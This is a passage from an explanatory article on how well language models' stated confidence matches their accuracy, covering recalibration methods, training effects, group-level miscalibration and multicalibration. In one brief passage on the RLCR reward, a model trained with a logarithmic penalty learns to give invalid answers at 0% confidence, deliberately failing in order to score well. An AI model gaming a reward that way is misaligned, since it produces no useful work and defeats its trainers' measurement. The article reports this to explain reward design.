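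The questions describe no particular person, so there is no single right answer. The score is instead the true probability that the guess is within range, which comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each sex and age *i*, a life table gives *q*ᵢ, the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. A person who has already reached age *a* dies at age *i* with probability

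$$P(i) = (1-q_a)(1-q_{a+1})\cdots(1-q_{i-1})\,q_i$$

because the person must survive every year up to *i* and then die in that one. Adding up *P*(*i*) for all the ages within range of the guess gives the score. Suppose the chance of dying is 6% at age 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. For a man who has reached 80, a guess of 81 with a one-year range covers all three ages. The probabilities are 0.06, 0.94 × 0.07 and 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, which add up to about 20%, so a calibrated model would state 20%. The difficulty of a question is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve.

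On the one-year questions, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of their guesses was 9.6%, making them overconfident by 24.6 points. On the 20-year questions, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, making them underconfident by 11.5 points. From the one-year to the 20-year questions, confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, so the slope *b* is about 0.56.

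These two results are enough to produce almost any headline. A test with 32% one-year questions and 68% twenty-year questions would show zero average overconfidence, since

$$0.32 \times 24.6 - 0.68 \times 11.5 \approx 0$$

Mean confidence and accuracy would both be about 66%. The same models would look overconfident by 6.5 points on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, and underconfident on a test of only 20-year questions.

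The models differed greatly in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this by the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 0 if confidence keeps pace with difficulty and about 1 if confidence does not respond at all. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and in effect stated about 80% confidence whatever the range. The reasoning models' guesses had an average probability of 54.2% and the chat models' 52.8%, where the best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so better guesses do not explain the difference in slope. The chat models also did not have to infer how hard a question was, because every question states the range.

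Some models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. When Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers with neither weak nor strong evidence, the average slopes barely changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. But fewer than 50 answers remained for each of those three models, so the contrast depends mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those two had 692 and 483 answers remaining, with slopes of 0.18 and 0.26.

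*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), however, cites a study in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. It also cites a comparison that found the hard-easy effect in larger models and overconfidence at every level in smaller ones, which fits the row for Llama 3.1 8B in the table above.

### Results on current models

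The models in Michael and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, but the calibration of newer models also varies widely between question sets. On Confidence Bench, the 200 private questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. Their calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, was therefore at most 0.32, because it can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. Both models had a higher calibration error on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by subject experts. In the company's results from February 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an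 error of 0.50.

This is probably due in part to how Scale AI chose the questions, since it considered only those that several leading models of the time had failed. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and an examiner keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on the remaining set is still 80% but its accuracy is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not exist when Scale AI filtered the questions, but newer models are likely to share some of their predecessors' mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a model that confidently gives the correct answer is marked wrong. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

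A model can also select the questions itself. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They dropped 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model settled nine of the other 87 (10%) in about three weeks of attempts. Its mean stated probability was 62%, which implied that it would settle about 54.

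The hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on unsolved problems, and selecting the highest of many noisy estimates makes it worse, because those include a disproportionate number of overestimates. The estimates still had some value for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes this is weak evidence, but a mathematician with limited computing time would do better to start with the highest-rated problems.

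On easy questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller, and models are usually underconfident rather than overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six current models on reading values from charts. Claude Fable 5 was right 97% of the time with a mean confidence of 89%, and three other models were underconfident by 1 to 6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated on average, with 97% accuracy and 98% confidence. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least accurate model, was clearly overconfident, with 84% accuracy and 98% confidence.

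Hard questions do not always produce overconfidence. The unknowable questions on Confidence Bench were the hardest for the human volunteer, who got 28% right, but the models tended to be underconfident on them, perhaps because they are so plainly unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Overconfidence is more likely when a hard question looks easy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem did the most damage on the problems that the models had rated as easy.

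Some confidence signals track problem difficulty better than others. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined the difficulty of a competition mathematics problem as the share of other models that failed it. They reworded each problem in seven ways, for example by reordering the premises or translating it into Chinese, and counted how many pairs of answers disagreed. This count had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.56 on one problem set and 0.53 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. The count remained informative among problems the model had answered correctly, so it does more than detect the model's own errors. However, it requires seven extra answers per question.

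### What recalibration learns from

A developer who knows that a model is overconfident can adjust its numbers after the fact. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists three common ways to do this: Platt scaling, histogram binning and temperature scaling. Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the frequency observed in its bin. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, is simpler still. A model that chooses among options computes a raw score *z* for each, and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T* first:

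$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting *T* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher *T* brings them closer together, and a lower *T* spreads them apart. If two options have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. The developer sets *T* to the value that gives the best logarithmic score (the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct option) on a sample of questions with known answers.

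In temperature scaling, *T* is fitted to a single sample of questions. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 88% on every question in a hard sample, but only 73% of its answers are right. A temperature of 2 corrects this by lowering the stated confidence to 73%. On an easier sample, where the stated confidence is also 88% but 95% of the answers are right, the same temperature again lowers the stated confidence to 73%, which widens the gap from 7 percentage points to 22.

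Jev, a commercial product, chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Verne, had it sort customer messages into 77 categories. Its mean confidence was 88.1%, but it was right on only 79.5% of the messages. Islam then fitted a temperature on 50 labeled messages and tested it on others. The median calibration error fell from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058, presumably because a temperature is a single number and can't correct errors that vary with confidence. Answers at full confidence were right 97.5% of the time and hardly needed adjusting, while answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. In 6.2% of messages, Jev had given the correct category a probability of exactly zero, which no temperature can raise.

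Islam also cites an audit of Jev on Texas police reports of car crashes, which found the opposite fault. The probabilities were not extreme enough, and recalibration had to spread them out. A temperature fitted on the banking messages would have pulled them closer together and made calibration on the crash reports worse, even though each correction worked well on its own task. Fifty labels take little effort to collect, so the practical answer is to collect new ones for each task. The survey also mentions a method that trains a recalibrator to adapt to new data from a few unlabeled examples, but such a method still depends on the new data resembling some of its training data.

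### How training changes confidence

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Later stages reward something else. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being right, and training awards one point for a right answer. Giving the two answers 60% and 40% of the time scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer toward 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

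*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training on a small model, Qwen3-4B, over seven tasks. It concludes that training on example text naturally produces calibration, while optimizing for reward causes overconfidence.

Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward, can have a similar effect. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before this training and much less so afterwards. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 and reports that such training also compresses models' written confidence toward certainty. Michael and colleagues suggest that this happens because people may prefer answers that sound assured.

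An obvious remedy is to include calibration in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a method called RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence *c* next to its answer and receives

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 70% confidence earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

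$$E[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of success, and the first increases with that chance, so the model gains from both accurate confidence and correct answers.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, on a toy prediction task where success was unlikely. The model soon learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, the model reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02 on the same task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can score higher by deliberately failing and reporting no confidence than by trying to answer correctly.

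But RLCR does not remove the hard-easy effect. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and then compared two test sets. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. ECE fell during training, but the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It mostly shifted among a few frequently used high confidence values until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

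Their explanation is that this kind of training can reinforce only what the model already does. The model writes an answer with a confidence, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to write that number again. The push on each number is proportional to how often the model writes it:

$$\text{push on } c_i = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes a given number, *u* is the expected reward for that number, and *ū* is the average reward over all numbers. If the model writes "30%" once in 1,000 answers, training barely changes the probability that it writes "30%", even on a question where 30% is correct.

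Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before the reward training, in which the model learns from examples with constructed confidences. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of right answers and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 20 times out of 50, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. Each target value appears equally often in the examples, so low confidences are no longer rare. Across 16 test sets, some of them outside mathematics, the added stage reduced calibration error and improved discrimination for all five reward methods.

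### What trained confidence tracks

A model that has learned to predict its own success may have learned something general, or only which topics it is good at. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training and test questions came from different topics within each field. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

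They compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that puts 95% on one of four options and splits the rest evenly has a consistency of 0.82 whether or not that option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.95 if the option is correct and below 0.02 if it is wrong.

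After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73 on the test questions, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models wrote before training. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because the trained predictions came from a formula applied to the models' internal activations, not from written numbers. On the medical questions, however, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The model often picked the same wrong option every time, and it predicted success on many of those questions. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, though its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

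On arithmetic the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training ones, while the medical test questions covered whole specialties absent from training, such as ophthalmology. To check whether this difference was the cause, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every field. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across about 38,000 test questions, predictions steadily tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

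So the training taught the model to estimate its confidence in two ways. The first uses how well the model does on familiar kinds of question, and is accurate only for those kinds. The second uses how settled the model's answer is, which works on any topic but misses errors that the model makes consistently. A test on questions like the training ones mostly measures the first, so it will overstate how well the confidence works elsewhere. Yax and colleagues suspect that the second method's limit is fundamental, since a false claim from the training text may be as settled in a model as a true one. Their evidence comes from small models that recalled facts without reasoning, and a model that can work through a problem or look up a source has other ways to find such errors.

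### Asking for confidence in a different way

Miao and Ungar found that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters contain more information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. From the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, they could predict how often it would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, even when the prompt did not mention confidence. The pattern of activity that predicted written confidence was almost unrelated to the one that predicted accuracy. The two patterns agreed weakly when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, and conflicted when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. This is a reason to ask for the rating separately, which is easier than changing the model. Miao and Ungar also adjusted the activations so that the written number matched the internal estimate, and report that calibration improved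 by a factor of four to seven. They needed labeled answers to find the accuracy pattern, so this method also depends on a particular sample of questions.

A model's written confidence may reflect its decision to give an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is correct. In some experiments, a model answers a question, states its confidence, and then chooses whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. As Yax and colleagues note, written confidence matches that choice better than it matches whether the answer is right. Token probabilities match correctness better than they match the choice. A high written confidence would then mean something like "I am going with this answer", and there is less reason to expect it to fall when questions get harder.

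Models rate an answer higher when the prompt presents it as their own, which fits this reading. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore had the prompt present the model's answer as the user's and then ask how likely it was to be correct. This improved calibration by up to 26% across six open-weight models, without retraining. Because the method works by lowering confidence, it should help on question sets where a model is overconfident but could worsen calibration on easy ones, where many models are already underconfident.

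It may also help to ask a model about something other than its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate each of their answers from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best scale for each model raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points over confidence on average, though picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. Effort was most informative for reasoning problems, while ability and confidence were most informative for questions that required recalling facts, so a developer who chose a scale using one kind of task could choose the wrong one for another.

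## How a good average hides badly calibrated groups

Calibration can also differ between groups of questions within a single test, and the errors can cancel in the average. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. It gives 600 of them in one language, where it is right 90% of the time, and 400 in another, where it is right 65% of the time. That makes 540 + 260 = 800 right answers, so accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero. But the stated confidence is 10 points too low in the first language and 15 points too high in the second. Someone who wants to check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right should check every answer in the second language, but will check none if they rely on the stated 80%.

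Changing the bins would not reveal the problem, because every answer has the same confidence. Recalibration based only on confidence can't fix it either, because it changes every 80% to the same new number.

Calibration within groups is a stricter requirement. It asks that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

for every confidence level *p* and every group *g*. If the groups don't overlap and together cover every case, calibration within each of them guarantees calibration overall, because the overall frequency at any level is a weighted average of the group frequencies. As the example shows, the reverse doesn't hold. Stating 90% in the first language and 65% in the second would satisfy the requirement, and would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.145.

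### Calibration across languages

The calibration of real models differs between languages by as much as in the example. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human-translated multiple-choice questions. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on a general-knowledge exam in 15 languages.

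| | English | Average of the other 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

A developer who tested LLaMA3 only in English would conclude that it was well calibrated. Olmo3 is the one exception to the pattern, and only because it is so poorly calibrated in English.

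The errors also differ in direction. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Its accuracy was 12 points lower outside English and its ECE only 6 points higher, so harder questions alone could explain the gap in calibration. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English when Zhou and colleagues pooled the languages. The hard-easy effect can't explain that, because LLaMA3's accuracy was 20 points lower in those languages, which should have pushed it toward overconfidence.

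The pooled result hides differences of its own. In Chinese, LLaMA3 was right only 23% of the time and had an ECE of 42 points. Underconfidence can account for at most 23 of those points, since confidence can't fall below zero, so the model must have been substantially overconfident on many Chinese questions. (The Brier score given for Chinese, 0.196, is much too low for an error of that size, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

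Training data probably explains part of the gap between languages. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119, and the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5 to 1.6 in Qwen3. On a reading test in 122 languages, LLaMA3's confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better in languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.66).

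Zhou and colleagues also measured the models' confidence at each layer, the successive stages of computation that lead to an answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it peaked a few layers earlier. To correct this, they average the confidence from the better-calibrated layers for each language and then recalibrate each language separately, which requires graded questions in every language.

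### Finding groups that nobody listed

Testing languages separately is straightforward because anyone can see which language a question is in. Other groups may have no label, or may not have occurred to anyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such groups using only the questions, the model's confidence and whether each answer was right. They define a miscalibration field, which assigns every question *x* its own gap:

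$$\delta(x) = P(\text{correct} \mid x) - c(x)$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence. The field is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident.

Nobody can observe this gap on a single question. If the model states 80%, the outcome minus the confidence is either +0.2 or −0.8, and neither figure says much about the true chance. The method therefore averages over similar questions:

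$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - c_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The sum runs over graded training questions, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight *K* is larger for questions more similar to *x*. Smooth ECE instead averages over answers with similar confidence, so overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another.

The hard part is deciding which questions are similar. A small neural network uses the language model's internal activations to place each question on a kind of map, where distance determines the weight each question gets in a local average. If overconfident and underconfident questions are mixed together on the map, their errors cancel and the local averages come out near zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train the network to make the squared local averages as large as possible. The network could do this trivially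 by scattering the questions so widely that none has neighbors, because each average would then reflect a single outcome. To prevent this, they add a penalty for questions with too few neighbors.

They first tried the method on artificial data with a known true field. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters, with accurate confidence in one, too much in another and too little in the third. Where the stated confidence was 50%, for example, the true probabilities in the three clusters were 50%, 27% and 73%. A reliability diagram of all the points together looked close to perfect. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on held-out points, although the method had no information about which cluster a point belonged to.

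They then studied twelve small base models (the appendix names only ten) on four benchmarks. Three consist of exam questions, and the fourth involves predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For each of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, they selected the held-out questions with an estimated gap of more than 5 points in either direction, and measured the smooth ECE separately for the overconfident and underconfident groups. In 18 pairs, the worse group had a smooth ECE at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set, and this group contained 41% of the test questions on average. In the other 30 pairs, the excess was smaller or absent, and some models were overconfident nearly everywhere.

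A search for the worst region will find something even in pure noise. To measure this effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels for six combinations of model and dataset and repeated the whole search 20 times for each. The largest excess with the real labels was 0.135, for Qwen3-8B on the preference data, where the shuffled searches averaged 0.063. For Llama-3.2-3B on one of the exams, the figures were 0.124 and 0.025. In three combinations, the shuffled searches found essentially nothing. The search itself may therefore account for nearly half of the largest excess, but real structure remains in all six combinations.

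Adding the estimated gap to the model's confidence, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1, reduced the error in both kinds of region without increasing it elsewhere. Temperature scaling, which uses only the confidence, improved the overall figure but often worsened calibration on questions where it was already good. The method has practical drawbacks. The benchmarks supplied between 12,000 and 193,000 graded questions, far more than most developers have for a new task. The regions on the map are also unlabeled, so someone still has to read the questions in each one and work out what they have in common.

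### Multicalibration

Scores can be calibrated within each of a few groups and still be wrong for many people in those groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a lender that scores applicants from a poor community in which few people repay. The lender could focus on predicting everyone else and give every member of the community the same low probability, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated within the community, but members who were likely to repay could not get a loan.

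They propose multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group of a large collection at once. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, in every group *S* and at every predicted value *v*,

$$\left|\,v - \text{average true probability among members of } S \text{ with prediction } v\,\right| \le \alpha$$

The definition exempts a fraction α of each group, to allow for predicted values that very few members share. Groups can overlap, and there can be millions of them. For example, if each group is defined by the values of four attributes, 50 yes-or-no attributes give about 3.7 million groups.

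The collection can't contain every possible group, because no uncertain predictor is calibrated on the group of answers that turned out wrong. Nobody could have identified that group beforehand, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the collection to groups that a simple computation can identify from the data available at the time of prediction.

The algorithm is a loop:

1. Sort the cases into cells, each consisting of one group at one confidence level.
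2. Find a cell in which the confidence differs from the observed frequency by more than α.
3. Shift the confidence of every case in that cell by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such cell remains.

Repetition is necessary because groups overlap, so a correction for one can upset another. Suppose the 1,000 answers from the opening example also divide by topic:

| | Medical | Other |
| --- | --- | --- |
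| First language | 200 answers, 80% right | 400 answers, 95% right |
| Second language | 200 answers, 50% right | 200 answers, 80% right |

The collection has four overlapping groups, namely the two languages and the two topics. All answers start at 80%. A version of the loop that always makes the most valuable correction proceeds as follows, breaking ties arbitrarily:

| Cell | Answers | Observed frequency | Brier score afterwards |
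| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second language, at 80% | 400 | 65% | 0.151 |
| Other topics, at 80% | 400 | 95% | 0.142 |
| Medical, at 65% | 200 | 50% | 0.1375 |
| Other topics, at 65% | 200 | 80% | 0.133 |

After four corrections, the confidence is right for every combination of language and topic, even though the list of groups did not include these combinations. This is partly luck, because the loop guarantees calibration only for the listed groups, and errors in different combinations can still cancel out within a listed group.

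The loop has to stop because every correction lowers the Brier score by a minimum amount. Take a cell that holds a share *m* of all cases, and let Δ be the observed frequency minus the stated confidence. Shifting the confidence by Δ changes the mean squared error in the cell by

$$\overline{(c + \Delta - y)^2} - \overline{(c - y)^2} = \Delta^2 - 2\Delta\,\overline{(y - c)} = -\Delta^2$$

since the average of *y* − *c* in the cell is Δ. Over all cases, the Brier score falls by *m*Δ². In the first correction above, that is 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009. If the loop ignores cells with less than 1% of the cases or a gap below 5 points, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. The score started at 0.16 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 6,400 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same kind of argument to bound the number of corrections for a simpler version that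 shifts whole groups.

Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration does not require sacrificing accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor has a multicalibrated counterpart whose squared error is at most 6α higher, and that large changes to the predictions are improvements.

### Reliability predictors for language models

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) apply the loop to a language model's answers in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They leave the model unchanged and correct a separate score that estimates whether each answer is right. Earlier work had used topics as the groups, on the grounds that confidence needs to be trustworthy for medical questions in particular.

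Errors can still cancel within a topic. Among Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions, Fedorova and colleagues examined those with a topic-corrected confidence between 70% and 80%. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so these answers looked well calibrated overall. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 90.6% on the remaining 53 answers. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The percentages imply that the first group had only 34 answers, but its 26-point gap between confidence and accuracy is about three times the standard error for a sample of that size.

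They therefore added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second language model assigned the labels. The table gives the Brier score on held-out questions from four benchmarks.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
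| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, provided between 65% and 86% of the total improvement, so it is a sensible first step for anyone with a badly calibrated score. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by another 4.5% to 15%. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the reasoning groups seem to have helped mainly by separating right answers from wrong ones within each topic.

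Using reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, compared with ordinary recalibration, even though the loop had no information about topics. In all six topics that Fedorova and colleagues plot, high confidence scores were too high for answers with hesitant reasoning, so one correction improved several topics. They note that such cues may transfer better to new kinds of question than topics do, but the loop still needs graded answers similar to those it will be used on.

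### MCGrad at Meta

Multicalibration remained largely theoretical for years. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to the need for users to specify the groups. At Meta, where most of them work, they found that engineers struggled to say which groups mattered. With their method, MCGrad, users supply only features, such as age and country, and the algorithm searches for the miscalibrated groups.

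MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. A branch of a tree in effect defines a group, such as users over 40 in Brazil. The trees also take the original model's prediction as a feature, so a branch can pick out a group at a particular confidence level, like the cells in the loop above. Correcting the predictions can create new errors, so further rounds train new trees on the corrected predictions. Training stops when another round no longer helps on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

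On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst group's miscalibration by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for an implementation of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm. That comparison covered a very large set of automatically generated groups, most of which the original algorithm was not set up to correct. On the short lists of groups it was set up to correct, the original algorithm reduced the measure by 36% and MCGrad by 54%. MCGrad is also fast enough for a website. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the original algorithm took about 5,000.

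Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. On a second platform, it improved ECE for 86% of 120 models and cut it by 54% for the median model. But in a later round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues attribute this mostly to mistakes in how engineers set up training and test data.

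These results are impressive, but the production figures measure overall calibration and predictive performance, so they don't directly show how much calibration improved within groups. The models also make yes-or-no predictions from tables of features. Tax and colleagues suggest that the method could handle text converted into numerical representations, but have not tried this.

### The cost of small groups

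Each additional group divides the data further. Estimating a frequency near 80% to within 5 points, at two standard errors, requires about 256 graded answers. With 12 groups and 10 confidence levels, there are 120 cells, which would require about 31,000 graded answers if they were spread evenly. Real answers are spread unevenly because models concentrate their confidence on a few high values and some groups are small.

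The theoretical guarantees are more demanding still. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also with

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles the bound. Halving the tolerated error α multiplies it by 45. This is an upper limit for the worst case, and practical methods often need less, but precision is clearly much more expensive than variety.

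Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, find the same logarithmic growth when only some kinds of label are available. They show how to estimate multicalibration error from, for example, known positive cases and unlabeled ones, if the overall share of positives is known. That could save some grading. But their measure weights each group's error by the group's size, so a group with 1% of the cases can add at most 0.01, however badly calibrated the model is for that group.

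Correcting small groups separately can do more harm than good. Rafe and Das (2026) studied this in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, using a related guarantee that a model's set of possible answers should contain the true one 90% of the time. They predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a five-option survey question about AI, and divided respondents into 12 groups by race and education. Each group had between 32 and 355 people available for calibration.

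With a single cut-off for everyone, coverage differed by 13.5 points on average between the best- and worst-served groups. Separate cut-offs for each group should have narrowed this difference but widened it to 14.7 points. For Black college graduates, with 45 people for calibration, coverage rose from 86.7% to 92.5%, overshooting the 90% target. Much of the difference between groups, however, is noise in the test. The standard error for a group of 32 is about 5 points, so the highest and lowest of 12 groups would be far apart even if every group had exactly 90% coverage. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over 100 random splits of the data before comparing groups, the difference with the single cut-off was only 5.6 points.

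One compromise is to move each group only part of the way from the common cut-off to its own. Rafe and Das gave the group's own cut-off a weight of *n*/(*n* + 50), where *n* is the number of people in the group. The weight was 0.39 for the smallest group and 0.88 for the largest. This brought the difference back to 13.3 points, no real improvement on the single cut-off. The same compromise can be used for stated probabilities, and is sensible when a group has only a few dozen graded answers.

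Groups that nobody thought of, or that the data can't identify, stay unchecked. MCGrad can find any group that its features define, but if no feature records whether a user writes in a regional dialect, it can't correct errors specific to that dialect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that multicalibration can't help the creditworthy members of a disadvantaged community if the only attribute available is membership in that community.

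### The conflict with equal error rates

Calibration within groups can conflict with another common idea of fairness, that a system should make mistakes equally often in each group. This conflict drew public attention in 2016 over COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

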